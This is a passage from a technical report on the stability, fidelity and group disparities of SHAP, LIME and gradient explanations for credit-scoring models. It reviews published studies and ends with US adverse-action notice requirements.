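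Rerun variation in SHAP comes largely from the random choice of background rows. In a linear model, the rows affect an input's SHAP value only through the input's average over them, which the coefficient multiplies. Over K rows, that average has a standard deviation of σⱼ/√K, where σⱼ is the standard deviation of input j, so

standard deviation of φⱼ = |bⱼ| × σⱼ / √K

With 100 rows, the sampling noise is 0.8 × 1/10 = 0.08 for utilisation and 0.06 for missed payments. The lender can remove it by using each input's average over all the training data instead of a sample.

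In the model with the product term, an unusual background value of one input also changes the contribution of the other. For the applicant with u = 1 and m = 2, a single background row with values a and c gives utilisation a SHAP value of (1 − a)(1.3 + 0.25c). If a and c are independent and normally distributed, 100 rows give these results:

| | Linear model | With product term |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value of u | 0.8 ± 0.08 | 1.3 ± 0.13 |
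| SHAP value of m | 1.2 ± 0.06 | 1.7 ± 0.10 |
| Lead of m over u | 0.4 ± 0.10 | 0.4 ± 0.21 |
| Runs that rank u first | 0.003% | 3% |

Missed payments have the largest attribution in both models, by 0.4 on average, but the interaction in the nonlinear model doubles the noise in that gap. As a result, the ranking reverses in about one run in 35, compared with almost never in the linear model.

### Small changes in an applicant's data

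Agarwal and colleagues object that the instability ratio can blame an explainer for being right. In the neural network above, the model really does react three times as strongly to utilisation once the second node is on, so a faithful gradient has to jump. They propose measures of relative stability, the simplest of which compares percentage changes:

relative input stability = largest value of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

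The divisions by e(x) and x apply to each entry separately. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable explanation. Relative representation stability replaces the denominator with the percentage change in the model's internal calculations, such as the outputs of its hidden nodes. Relative output stability uses the change in the log-odds. These two measures therefore don't penalise a change in the explanation where the model's behaviour has changed as well.

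When changes are measured as percentages, a contribution that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts the same as one that goes from 0.8 to 1.6, because both have doubled. SHAP values are close to zero whenever an input is near its average, so a tiny change in an unimportant factor can dominate the score.

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) used these measures in *OpenXAI* to compare logistic regression with a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 nodes each. The table gives the logarithm of relative input stability, so lower values mean more stable attributions.

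| Explainer | German Credit, logistic | German Credit, network | COMPAS, logistic | COMPAS, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Gradient | 0.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 8.9 | 11.6 | 11.4 | 17.3 |
| LIME | 9.6 | 11.8 | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| SHAP | 10.0 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Random numbers | 12.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 | 13.1 |

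Every real explainer was more stable on logistic regression than on the network. If the scores are natural logarithms, the network's gradients were about 24 times as unstable as logistic regression's on German Credit and 10 times as unstable on COMPAS. The gap also appears in relative output stability, where the gradient's score on German Credit rises from −0.2 for logistic regression to 3.2 for the network, so the network's steeper response is not the only cause. Logistic regression's gradients would be constant on the log-odds scale, so the benchmark presumably explained probabilities.

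Stability scores differ far more between explainers than between models. SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad all rely on random sampling here, and their scores are close to those of random numbers. This is probably because the benchmark changed continuous inputs by a standard deviation of only 0.00001, and sampling noise does not shrink with the size of the change. Dividing that noise by such a small number gives a very large ratio for any model. These scores therefore probably measure how much attributions vary between reruns more than how sensitive they are to the applicant's data. On Give Me Some Credit, LIME was even slightly more stable for the network than for logistic regression.

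The size of the disturbance could also explain why two papers that share authors disagree about SmoothGrad. In *Rethinking Stability*, where the disturbances had a standard deviation of 0.05, SmoothGrad gave the most stable explanations on the representation and output measures. In the other paper, where the disturbances were 5,000 times smaller, it did far worse than the plain gradient.

The German Credit models are also poor examples of what a lender would use. The logistic regression was 64% accurate and the network 61.5%, although predicting repayment for everyone would be about 70% accurate. The benchmark gave extra weight to the rarer class during training, which lowers overall accuracy. The COMPAS models were both about 85% accurate, so comparing them is fairer, and it leads to the same conclusion.

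### Running the same explainer twice

Hwang and colleagues studied the variation in SHAP explanations when a lender reruns the method and changes nothing else, variation they call explanation multiplicity. Two of their four datasets covered credit, and the others covered diabetes and incomes in Virginia. They trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, a standard neural network and a transformer on each dataset. One seed controlled model training and another controlled the choice of 100 background rows. They ran SHAP five times under each setup and compared all ten pairs of runs for each person.

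They compared the explanations in three ways. The plain distance between two lists of SHAP values measures how much the values changed. The top-three distance is the share of inputs in either top three that appear in only one of them, so replacing one of the three gives 2/4, or 0.5. Rank-biased overlap compares the first input in each list, then the first two, then the first three and so on, giving more weight to the top. For comparison, they generated artificial pairs of rankings by randomly disturbing a common order, and counted how often real pairs differed by more than the artificial ones.

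For the top three, the yardstick turns out to be lower than the smallest possible change, so the count is just the share of run pairs whose top three inputs differed. These are the results for the transformer with the model held fixed:

| Dataset | People | Inputs | Top three differ | Leading input differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
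| Virginia incomes | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, two runs of the same explainer on the same model ranked different inputs first in 42.9% of cases. For 68% of borrowers, the leading input differed between at least two of the five runs. Across the five models and three ways of choosing background rows, the share of run pairs with a different top three ranged from about 10% to 65%.

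A lender with hundreds of inputs might see attributions change substantially between runs, even with plentiful data. In an extra test on heart records with 278 inputs, the leading input differed in 34% to 38% of run pairs, but that dataset covers only 420 patients and the result may not apply to lenders.

The study includes no logistic regression, so it can't show how much of this variation a lender would avoid by using a linear model, or whether the transformer's curvature causes it. Give Me Some Credit has ten inputs, and the computing budget was enough to cover all 1,024 subsets of them, so most of the variation on that dataset probably comes from the background rows. If the lender sampled those rows, they would also add noise to a linear model's SHAP values.

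Explanations could vary between runs even when the model was confident in its prediction. One German Credit applicant had a 94% predicted chance of being a bad risk. In one run, the top three inputs were the loan amount, existing credits and loan duration. In another, they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. No two of the five runs had the same top three. This was an extreme case. The typical applicant in that dataset had three inputs that each appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

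### When a different answer does no harm

A change in the leading input can be harmless if two inputs are nearly tied. For an applicant with u = 1 and m = 1.4, the linear model's exact SHAP values are 0.80 for utilisation and 0.84 for missed payments. With 100 background rows, the difference of 0.04 has a standard deviation of 0.10, so utilisation ranks first in about a third of runs, and two runs disagree on the leading input 45% of the time. This disagreement rate is slightly higher than the transformer's on Give Me Some Credit, even though the linear model is the simplest in the report's examples.

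In this case, the two factors matter about equally, so a change in their order misleads people little. A lender that lists both gives the same explanation in either order, but a lender that reports only one reason gives a different explanation depending on which factor ranks first.

Near-ties could account for a good part of the 42.9%. In a separate check, Hwang and colleagues compared SHAP values from 100 random background rows with values from the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance, taken over all ten inputs together, was between 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points of predicted probability. Errors that small can reorder a list only if the contributions are already close. The researchers suggest that many inputs in this dataset have small and similar contributions. Measuring the gap between the first and second input for each borrower would settle the question, but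 they did not do this.

They also found that plain distance almost never exceeded its random benchmark, and they warn that this measure gives an illusion of stability. The warning is fair, but their benchmark is so high that the test is very easy to pass. For ten inputs, their formula sets it at about 12.5 percentage points, nearly twice the 6.7% default rate in the data, so a borrower's explanation could change substantially without coming near it.

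The results also pool everyone in the test set, more than nine in ten of whom did not default, whereas a lender mostly has to explain refusals. For several of the models on Give Me Some Credit, explanations varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. With so few defaulters, most of the confident predictions must concern safe borrowers. The leading reason for a refusal may therefore be more stable than 42.9% suggests, although the study gives no separate figure for refusals.

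For the German Credit applicant, the contribution of existing credits ranged from 0.4 to 8.4 percentage points over five runs, and its rank ranged from 2nd to 11th. Ties between features cannot explain a twentyfold difference in the contribution itself. Such a change can be harmful because someone who saw the high value might pay off and close a credit line, while someone who saw the low one would ignore it.

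### Training the model again

Explanations that change when a model is retrained are a different problem, because both the old and the new explanation can be correct. If the two models rely on different inputs, a faithful explainer should give different reasons for their decisions. An applicant still has cause to complain if they spent a year fixing what lowered their score under the old model and are then refused for something else under the new one.

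The random seed does not affect logistic regression as long as the algorithm runs to completion, because the training problem has a single best solution. The coefficients do change with new data. If the linear model above describes the population correctly, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.10 with 1,000 past loans and about 0.02 with 30,000. Removing one borrower from the 1,000 typically moves a coefficient by only about 0.003.

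Correlated inputs weaken this advantage. A correlation of r between two inputs multiplies their standard errors by roughly 1/√(1 − r²), which is 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 7 when r is 0.99. When r is 0.99, a standard error of 0.10 becomes 0.7, almost as large as the coefficient on utilisation. The two inputs can then swap ranks from one training sample to the next, as Caraker and colleagues' theorem on collinear inputs implies.

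Many different neural networks can fit the same data almost equally well. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that for any yes-or-no classifier there is another that makes the same decisions but has completely different gradients, except very close to the cut-off. They started with a bounded function that has any chosen gradients, then added a large constant wherever the original model refuses and subtracted it wherever the original approves. The constant makes the decisions match without changing the gradients.

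Two linear models that make the same decision for every possible combination of inputs must also rank the inputs identically. They share one straight boundary, so the coefficients of one are a positive multiple of the other's.

To see how much real networks differ, Black and colleagues trained 500 on each dataset with different random seeds, and another 500 that each left out one training record. They then compared gradients for the same person across randomly chosen models:

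| Data | What changed | Top five inputs in common | Rank correlation | People with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Random seed | 27% | 0.25 | 57% |
| German Credit | One record | 49% | 0.59 | 26% |
| Taiwan credit cards | Random seed | 76% | 0.75 | 8% |
| Taiwan credit cards | One record | 91% | 0.95 | 3% |

The last column is the share of people on whom at least two of 24 models disagreed. On German Credit, two networks that differed only in their seed shared between one and two of the top five inputs for the same person. That is little more than the overlap between two different people assessed by the same network, who shared one of five. The overlap between Taiwan networks was much higher, but the same few inputs matter for almost everyone in that dataset, so even two different people shared 55% of their top five.

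German Credit has only 800 training records in this experiment, so a lender with a large portfolio would see results closer to those for Taiwan. Kinks in a network's function also affect gradients more than other attributions, so SHAP values for the same networks may have varied less.

In *Leave-one-out Unfairness* (Black and Fredrikson, 2021), removing one person from the training data changed a deep model's predictions for up to 7% of the others. In one example from US census data, a network predicted with 87% confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed graduate earned more than $50,000. When it was retrained without the record of a 39-year-old service worker who had left school after 11th grade, it predicted the opposite. Removing that record changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset. Nobody could learn from a list of the graduate's own attributes that the prediction depended on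 another person's record. Black and Fredrikson also found that adversarial training, which is meant to make models resist small changes to the input, made the problem up to five times as common.

Tree ensembles seem steadier, at least in their overall rankings. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on the Taiwan data, changing only the random seed. The AUC stayed between 0.774 and 0.781. For each model they added up the size of every input's SHAP values over all accounts and ranked the inputs. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1:

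W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of models, n is the number of inputs, and S is the sum of squared differences between each input's total rank and the average total. Suppose two models rank three inputs 1, 2, 3 and a third model ranks them 1, 3, 2. The rank totals are 3, 7 and 8, so S is 14 and W is 0.78.

Lin and Wang found that some inputs kept a consistent rank across the models, and that this consistency depended on how important the input was. Ranking inputs over thousands of accounts averages out much of the variation that a single applicant would see, so the result is more useful to a bank validating its model than to someone who wants to know why they were refused.

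None of these studies retrained a linear model for comparison. Balfaqih and Arief (2026) did so in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, although their task was to predict whether medical supplies travelled by air or by surface. Their data covered 5,964 shipments with 47 inputs, 38 of which marked the destination country. They split the data 20 different ways, retrained each model on each split, and ranked the inputs by average SHAP value over 100 shipments.

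Logistic regression ranked all 47 inputs most consistently, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 between retrained models, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles. For the top five inputs, the tree ensembles were the most consistent. The average similarity between top-five lists was 0.80 for the boosted trees and 0.76 for the random forest, compared with 0.38 for one of the neural networks. On this measure, two lists that share four inputs have a similarity of 4/6, or 0.67.

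The reversal plausibly arose because the trees relied mostly on four numerical inputs, including weight and quantity, while logistic regression spread much of its attribution over country and product markers. If many of those markers have similar importance, small changes in the sample will keep reordering them. The trees' rankings changed mostly among inputs that hardly matter, and an applicant for credit would never see that part of the list. The trees were also more accurate, at about 87% against 84%.

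The exact freight figures don't transfer to credit scoring, because credit files don't contain the 38 destination countries in the freight data. But a scorecard that splits occupation or region into many categories could have the same problem, and the freight results are evidence against any general claim that linear models give more stable reasons after retraining.

### Reducing the variation

Rerun variation is the easiest kind to reduce. A lender can average the SHAP values from several runs, which has much the same effect as using more background rows. The noise falls with the square root of the number of rows. For the applicant in the product-term example, increasing the rows from 100 to 1,600 cuts the noise in the lead of missed payments from 0.21 to 0.05. On Give Me Some Credit, the same increase reduced the share of the transformer's run pairs with a different top three from 49% to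 19%.

The computing time is modest for a lender that explains only its refusals. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to produce explanations for 9,000 borrowers using 100 rows, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, using 1,600 rows would take under three minutes per applicant.

Some shortcuts make attributions more consistent but less accurate. Fixing the random seed makes the explainer return the same answer every time, but a different seed would still give a different answer. Replacing the background with a few typical borrowers found by K-means clustering also made runs agree closely. On Give Me Some Credit, though, the resulting top three differed from the one based on the full training data in 78% to 90% of comparisons. For the decision tree, it differed in 89% of comparisons, against 6% when the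 background was made up of randomly chosen rows. The attributions may be correct for the clustered background, but a lender that says it compares applicants with its past borrowers would be giving the wrong reasons.

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread between runs as well as the average. A lender could, for example, separate the inputs that reach the top three in at least four of five runs from those that do so less often. The German Credit applicant with the 94% prediction had no inputs in the first group. Seeing this, the lender's staff would at least know not to send out the list from the first run.

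Averaging several models reduces retraining variation in the same way. Black and colleagues found that gradients agreed more closely as they combined more networks, up to 20. They also designed a "selective ensemble", which makes a decision only when enough of its models agree:

1. The lender trains several networks with different seeds.
2. Each network votes to approve or refuse the applicant.
3. A statistical test checks whether the majority is too large to be a toss-up.
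4. If it is not, the ensemble gives no decision.

At the usual 5% significance level, a selective ensemble of five models can never reach a decision, because five coin flips all land the same way 6.25% of the time. An ensemble of ten models needs at least nine votes on one side, and one of 20 needs at least 15. With ten or more models, no two selective ensembles in the tests gave opposite decisions to the same person. However, ensembles of 20 networks trained on different seeds left 2.3% of people without a decision on the Taiwan data and 16.5% on German Credit, and a lender would have to pass those applicants to a loan officer.

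## Whether explanations are equally good for every group

Explanation disparity is a systematic difference in the quality of explanations between demographic groups. It can exist even when explanations are accurate and stable on average, and even when there is no outcome gap. For example, a lender might approve equal shares of men and women but give refused women the wrong reasons more often. In 2022, Dai and colleagues concluded that such disparities are more likely with nonlinear models, but their tables show the same number of significant disparities for logistic regression and a neural network. Another experiment from that year supports the claim better, though mostly for explanations from LIME, which approximates every model with a linear one.

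### What unequal explanations can cost

Suppose a lender refuses 100 people in each of two groups, A and B, and its letters give the true main reason to 90 people in group A but only 70 in group B. The other 10 people in group A and 30 in group B may then spend months fixing something that contributed little to the refusal.

Staff who review refusals can also miss more mistakes in one group than in another. Suppose 20 refusals in each group result from mistakes in credit files, and a reviewer spots a mistake only if the explanation names the input it affected. At the same rates, the reviewer would correct 18 refusals in group A and 14 in group B. Dai and colleagues describe a similar danger in medicine. If explanations show only for male patients that a model relies on irrelevant details such as the hospital's name, doctors will overrule the model for men and trust it for women.

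When explanations vary more between reruns for one group, a careful reviewer might run the explainer several times, use the result only if the runs agree, and so use explanations less often for that group. Differences between groups in the number of inputs an explanation lists are harder to judge. A longer list takes more effort to read, but it may be correct, because the model may use more inputs for that group.

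### How a bend in the model can affect one group

The small neural network from the first section shows how a disparity can arise in a model that has no information about groups. Its log-odds rise by 0.6 for each unit of utilisation (u) or missed payments (m) until u + m reaches 2, and by 1.8 after that. Suppose u + m is about 1 for applicants in group A and about 2, where the slope changes, for those in group B.

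LIME fits a straight line to artificial applicants around the real one. If their totals are spread evenly up to one unit either side of the real applicant's, the line fits the log-odds perfectly in group A. In group B, its slope is the average of the two slopes, 1.2. For an applicant at the bend, the line gives a PD of 38%, while the network gives 31%. If this applicant lowered utilisation by one standard deviation to improve their score, the line would predict that the log-odds fall by 1.2, but they would fall by only 0.6.

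A linear explainer describes a linear model exactly for both groups, because the model has no bends. This is a good reason to expect more disparity in explanation quality from nonlinear models, but it doesn't guarantee it, since the two groups may be equally close to the bends.

### The 162 tests by Dai and colleagues

Dai and colleagues trained logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden layers on the German Credit, COMPAS and Student Performance datasets. They compared groups by sex in German Credit and Student Performance, and by race in COMPAS. They explained each model with LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and MAPLE, which fits local approximations as LIME does.

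They split each dataset at random five times, trained on 80% of the records and averaged the quality of the explanations for each group in the other 20%. The five measures of quality were ground-truth fidelity, prediction-gap fidelity, stability, rerun variation and the number of inputs with an attribution above 0.01. Ground-truth fidelity requires coefficients, so they tested it only on logistic regression, with 18 tests. They ran 36 tests for each of the other four measures, for a total of 162.

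Each test compares five averages for one group with five for the other by ranking all ten. There are 252 ways to divide the ranks between the two groups. If every average in one group is higher than every average in the other, the p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. The next possible values are 0.016, 0.032 and 0.056, so a result could count as significant only if its p-value was 0.032 or lower.

The researchers report 30 significant disparities, or 18.5% of the tests:

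| Model | German Credit | Student Performance | COMPAS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Neural network | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |

Logistic regression and the network each have 15 significant cases, but logistic regression had 18 more tests, all of ground-truth fidelity. Without those, each model has 72 tests, of which 13 are significant for logistic regression and 15 for the network. At the usual 5% level, about 8 of the 162 tests would be significant by chance, or about 5 given the p-values that are possible here. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all 30 cases, but it could easily explain a difference of two between the models.

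The counts are also less reliable than they look, because many of the tests repeat one another. On German Credit, LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient all have a p-value of 0.032 for the prediction gap of logistic regression. All three report slopes, and a linear model ranks its inputs by slope in the same order for everyone, so they probably picked the same top five inputs and one finding was counted three times. SHAP and integrated gradients, which report contributions, both have a p-value of 0.056, slightly too high to be counted.

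The two significant group differences in ground-truth fidelity may come from the measure rather than from bad explanations. They occur for SHAP and integrated gradients, whose contributions the measure compares with the coefficients. Even exact contributions can rank the inputs differently from the coefficients, as they did for the applicant at (1, 2) in the linear model. If such applicants are more common in group B, SHAP will seem less faithful for that group even though every value is exact.

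The paper's text doesn't match its tables in places. The text attributes 80% of the significant stability disparities to the network, but the table of p-values shows three out of five, or 60%. For the number of inputs listed, the paper reports 11 significant cases, but 12 p-values are below 0.05. The omitted one is for SHAP on logistic regression with the Student Performance data. Including it would give logistic regression 16 significant cases to the network's 15, or 14 to 15 without ground-truth fidelity.

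German Credit, the only credit dataset of the three, provides the strongest evidence against the headline claim. It is also the least reliable for this purpose, because its codes do not reliably record sex. Without it, there are 12 significant cases for the network and 6 for logistic regression, or 7 if the omitted case is counted. These counts support the headline claim better than the full table does, but the remaining data describe pupils and defendants, not borrowers.

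The size of the disparities also supports the claim. The average difference between groups in prediction-gap fidelity tended to be larger for the network, even where it was not significant. The same was true of stability on German Credit. The network's results varied more from split to split, which makes a real difference harder to detect with only five.

Part of the wider gap could come from the network's steeper response to its inputs. For example, noise might move the network's PD by 6 points in one group and 4 in the other, and logistic regression's by 3 and 2. The gap between the groups would then be twice as large in points for the network, but the ratio would be the same for both models.

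The explainer mattered more than the model in these tests. Integrated gradients had significant disparities in 9 of 27 tests and SHAP in 8, while MAPLE had only one. Later papers have mostly repeated the result about neural networks. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, writes that explanations of neural networks "quite commonly have disparate fidelity across groups". This is correct, since 7 of the network's 18 fidelity tests showed significant disparities, but it leaves out the linear model.

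### Whether an explanation reproduces the decision

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a different notion of fidelity. Some explainers build a simple stand-in for the model, such as LIME's straight line. Fidelity here is the percentage of people who get the same decision from the stand-in as from the model, with decisions made at a 50% cut-off. The fidelity gap is the difference in that percentage between groups.

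They trained logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer on four datasets, leaving out the protected attribute. None of the datasets concerns credit. The nearest is Adult, a file of US incomes. These are the results for LIME, averaged over all pairs of groups where there are more than two:

| Data | Groups | Fidelity gap, logistic | Fidelity gap, network | Gap in mean error, logistic | Gap in mean error, network |
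|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult incomes | Sex | 2.4 points | 20.6 points | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Bar exam results | Race | 1.5 | 12.2 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Deaths in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Recidivism | Race | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The fidelity gap is wider for the network on every dataset, and about eight times as wide on Adult, the bar exam and recidivism. The researchers suggest that LIME's linear approximation fits logistic regression better than it fits a network. The wider gap is the strongest evidence in either experiment that nonlinear models lead to less equal explanations.

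The gap of 20.6 points suggests that men, not women, got the worse explanations. LIME matched the network 20.6 points less often for the worse-served group than for the other group, and 6.9 points less often than it did on average. Both figures can be right only if the worse-served group makes up about two-thirds of the sample, as men do in the Adult data. Balagopalan and colleagues also found with other explainers that the worst-served group was not always the minority.

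The 50% cut-off also accounts for some of the gap. A small error in LIME's line changes the decision for someone with a predicted probability of 49% but not for someone at 5%, so a group with many people near the cut-off will appear to have worse explanations. The gap for the same network was 3 points when fidelity was measured by AUC, which uses no cut-off.

SHAP had no fidelity gap for either model, but only because SHAP values always add up to the model's exact output for each person. Any list of numbers with the right total would score as well on this measure, even if it attributed the prediction to the wrong inputs. Limiting SHAP to fewer inputs than the model had did produce gaps, and LIME's gaps also grew with fewer inputs. A letter that lists only a few reasons is closer to these shortened explanations than to the full set.

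### When a stand-in misreports unfairness

An auditor might use such a stand-in to judge whether a model treats groups equally. Balagopalan and colleagues proved how far the answer can be off. Let B(x) be the model's output for a person and E(x) the stand-in's output, and write E(x) = B(x) + ε(x), where ε is the error. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

gap reported by E = gap in B + (mean error in group 1 − mean error in group 0)

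Suppose a lender's model refuses 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, but the stand-in refuses 30% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. The stand-in's mean error is −10 percentage points in group 1 and zero in group 0, so it shows a gap of 10 points when the real gap is 20.

The theorem depends on mean error, in which mistakes in opposite directions cancel. A stand-in that wrongly refuses 10% of group 1 and wrongly approves another 10% misclassifies 20% of the group but still gives the correct gap between groups. It would work well for an auditor measuring that gap, but it would be useless for explaining decisions to the people it gets wrong.

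The linear model sometimes does worse by this measure. On the Adult data, an auditor using LIME would misstate the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities by 1.9 points for logistic regression and 0.8 points for the network. Logistic regression also has the larger error on the intensive-care data.

Explanations of a whole model also give reason to doubt that one class of model always has smaller fidelity gaps between groups. When Balagopalan and colleagues approximated each model with a small decision tree, the gap on the Adult dataset was wider for logistic regression (4.5 points) than for the network (3.4 points). A tree can only approximate a steady slope with a series of steps. When they used a sum of curves, one per input, every gap for logistic regression was below one point, because such a sum can reproduce a linear model almost exactly. The disparity therefore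 seems to depend on how well the explainer's form can match the model's. A lender using logistic regression can avoid the problem by working directly from the coefficients instead of an approximation.

The researchers also simulated the harm to decisions, using a hypothetical law-school admissions officer who sees a model's prediction and an explanation. For good explanations, they took the officer's accuracy from an earlier study of people judging beer reviews: 92.8% when the model was right and 65.0% when it was wrong. For poor explanations, they assumed 90% and 68%, reasoning that a poor explanation can expose a wrong prediction.

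With those numbers and a model that is right 90% of the time, a fidelity gap of ten points leads to a difference of only about 0.2 points in correct decisions. The researchers themselves estimate over 200 wrong decisions among the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools each year. The simulation leaves out applicants who act on the wrong reason, which in lending may do more harm than the wrong decisions.

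### Causes in the data

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, tested what in the data can lead to a disparity, using simulated people in two groups of equal size, where they could change one thing at a time. They explained each model with LIME. Three changes widened the disparities, and each has a likely counterpart in lending:

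- They deleted part of the disadvantaged group's training records, so that the remaining records covered as little as 20% of the range in the test data. A lender that refused nearly everyone in a group with a poor record would have a similar hole in its data.
- They made the same input affect the outcome differently in each group. For example, a missed payment might be a worse sign in a group with steady incomes than in one with irregular incomes.
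- They hid an input that affected the outcome, as when a credit file leaves out rent payments.

All three changes affected neural networks more than linear models. The second and third also did so on the Adult data. The first probably affected linear models less because a linear model extends a single line across the gap in the data, and LIME can match that line anywhere, whereas a network can bend almost any way where it has no data to fit. In lending, the people in this gap are mostly those a lender would refuse, and they are the ones who need an explanation.

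Inputs that reveal group membership may also contribute. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues cut the intensive-care data down to ten inputs that contained little information about a patient's sex. The fidelity gaps then fell to 0.6 points or less, but gaps of up to 6.6 points remained when they used decision trees as the explainer and measured fidelity by AUC.

### Attempts to close the gap

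The simplest remedy is an explainer that isn't limited to a single straight line. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces LIME's straight line with connected line segments and changes how the artificial applicants are chosen. These changes significantly reduced the error of the local fit for several kinds of nonlinear classifier. In the small network above, such a fit could follow the bend and describe group B as accurately as group A. The paper compared methods, not demographic groups, so the effect on disparity is still a prediction.

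Balagopalan and colleagues kept the explainer linear but fitted it twice, giving more weight the second time to the artificial people it had got wrong. This narrowed the gaps between groups for the neural network on three datasets but had no effect on the recidivism data. Including equal numbers from each group in the explainer's training data mostly failed to narrow the gaps for the decision trees, and it substantially widened the gap for logistic regression on the intensive-care data.

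Training the model itself to be fairer gave mixed results. Training a network on the bar exam data to give the groups more equal predictions reduced the trees' fidelity gap from 7.4 points to 0.8. It also reduced the network's AUC for predicting exam results from 0.83 to 0.62, so the explanations became more equal partly because the network had become worse at predicting the results.

In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) made equally stable explanations across groups a goal of training. They average each person's SHAP and LIME attributions, disturb the inputs and add up the changes in the attributions. If the total change is D, the person's stability score is 1/(1 + D). A change of 0.25 gives a score of 0.80 and a change of 0.33 gives 0.75, so two groups with those average scores would have a disparity of 0.05. They train many networks and look for settings that balance this disparity against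 the approval gap and the AUC.

| Method, German Credit | Model | AUC | Gap in stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for equal explanations | Network | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial debiasing | Network | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Reweighing | Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Training under a fairness constraint | Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The two versions of logistic regression appear to give more equal explanations than the debiased network, and results on two sets of student records also favour linear models. However, the fairness methods differ as well as the models, so the type of model may not explain the difference. On German Credit, the network from the search matches the best linear result and has a slightly higher AUC, but its results may look better than they should because the search evaluated candidate networks on test data. The stability scores come from samples of only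 100 people.

A remedy can also aim at the wrong target. In a survey, Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a training method that penalises differences between groups in their attributions. For a linear model, the penalty reduces to

Σ bⱼ² × (average of input j in group 1 − average of input j in group 0)²

where both averages cover people with the same outcome. Suppose missed payments have a coefficient of 0.6 and defaulters in one group average 0.5 higher on them. That input adds 0.09 to the penalty, and halving its coefficient cuts this to 0.0225. The groups' explanations become more alike, but the model now gives less weight to missed payments, even if they predict default equally well in both groups. The contributions were already exact for everyone before the change. Two groups can have different reasons for refusal and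 equally good explanations.

The survey also argues that an explainer with access only to a model's outputs cannot certify that the explanations are fair. A dishonest lender could build a model that behaves fairly on the artificial applicants an explainer generates and unfairly on real ones. An auditor who can read the model's coefficients does not have to rely on testing it with artificial applicants.

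### Turning attributions into a letter

Few applicants can understand a list of SHAP values, so researchers have proposed using language models to rewrite them as a letter. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested whether this rewriting treats groups equally. On the German Credit dataset, they trained a random forest, took 100 applicants it rejected, and gave five language models each applicant's file and three largest SHAP values.

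The most common error was presenting a fact that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. In the German Credit data, having no checking account, no known savings or a "critical" credit history tends to lower the predicted risk, although each sounds bad. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct direction of effect for the three main inputs 98% of the time, GPT-4.1 93% and GPT-4o mini 60.5%.

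Errors like these can be more common for one group than another even when a language model handles each fact the same way for everyone. GPT-4o mini tended to name the checking account as the main reason whether or not it was. The checking account was the true main reason for 57% of the men and 38% of the women, so the letters named the right main reason for 90% of men and 65% of women. The figures by sex have the usual fault of this dataset's codes, but the same tendency would produce unequal error rates for any two groups whose main reasons differ.

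Hiding sex and age from the language model does not prevent this kind of disparity, because it comes from the other facts in the file. Hiding them did mostly remove differences in tone and in which facts the letters mentioned. Stated age could affect tone, as when GPT-4o mini wrote more negatively about older applicants after the researchers changed their stated age to 25. Across all four datasets, significant differences between groups disappeared only when the researchers hid these attributes and used one of the two most expensive language models.

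Van den Bulck and colleagues did not test a linear model. They gave the language models only a few SHAP values and the applicant's file, and a lender using logistic regression could supply the same inputs. The feature contributions from logistic regression would be exact, but a language model could still reverse their meaning when putting them into words, and could do so more often for one group.

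## Reasons for refusal and models that can state them exactly

Lenders in the United States and the European Union have to explain refusals whichever kind of model they use. A lender can read the reasons directly from a scorecard's points, but has to estimate them for a neural network or a large tree ensemble, using a tool such as SHAP. Some nonlinear models keep each input's contribution separate, so the lender can read exact reasons from them too, although even exact reasons can be hard for an applicant to use.

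### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the US law against discrimination in lending, gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. A lender can't just say that the applicant missed its qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards, according to the text quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a thread on a bankers' forum.

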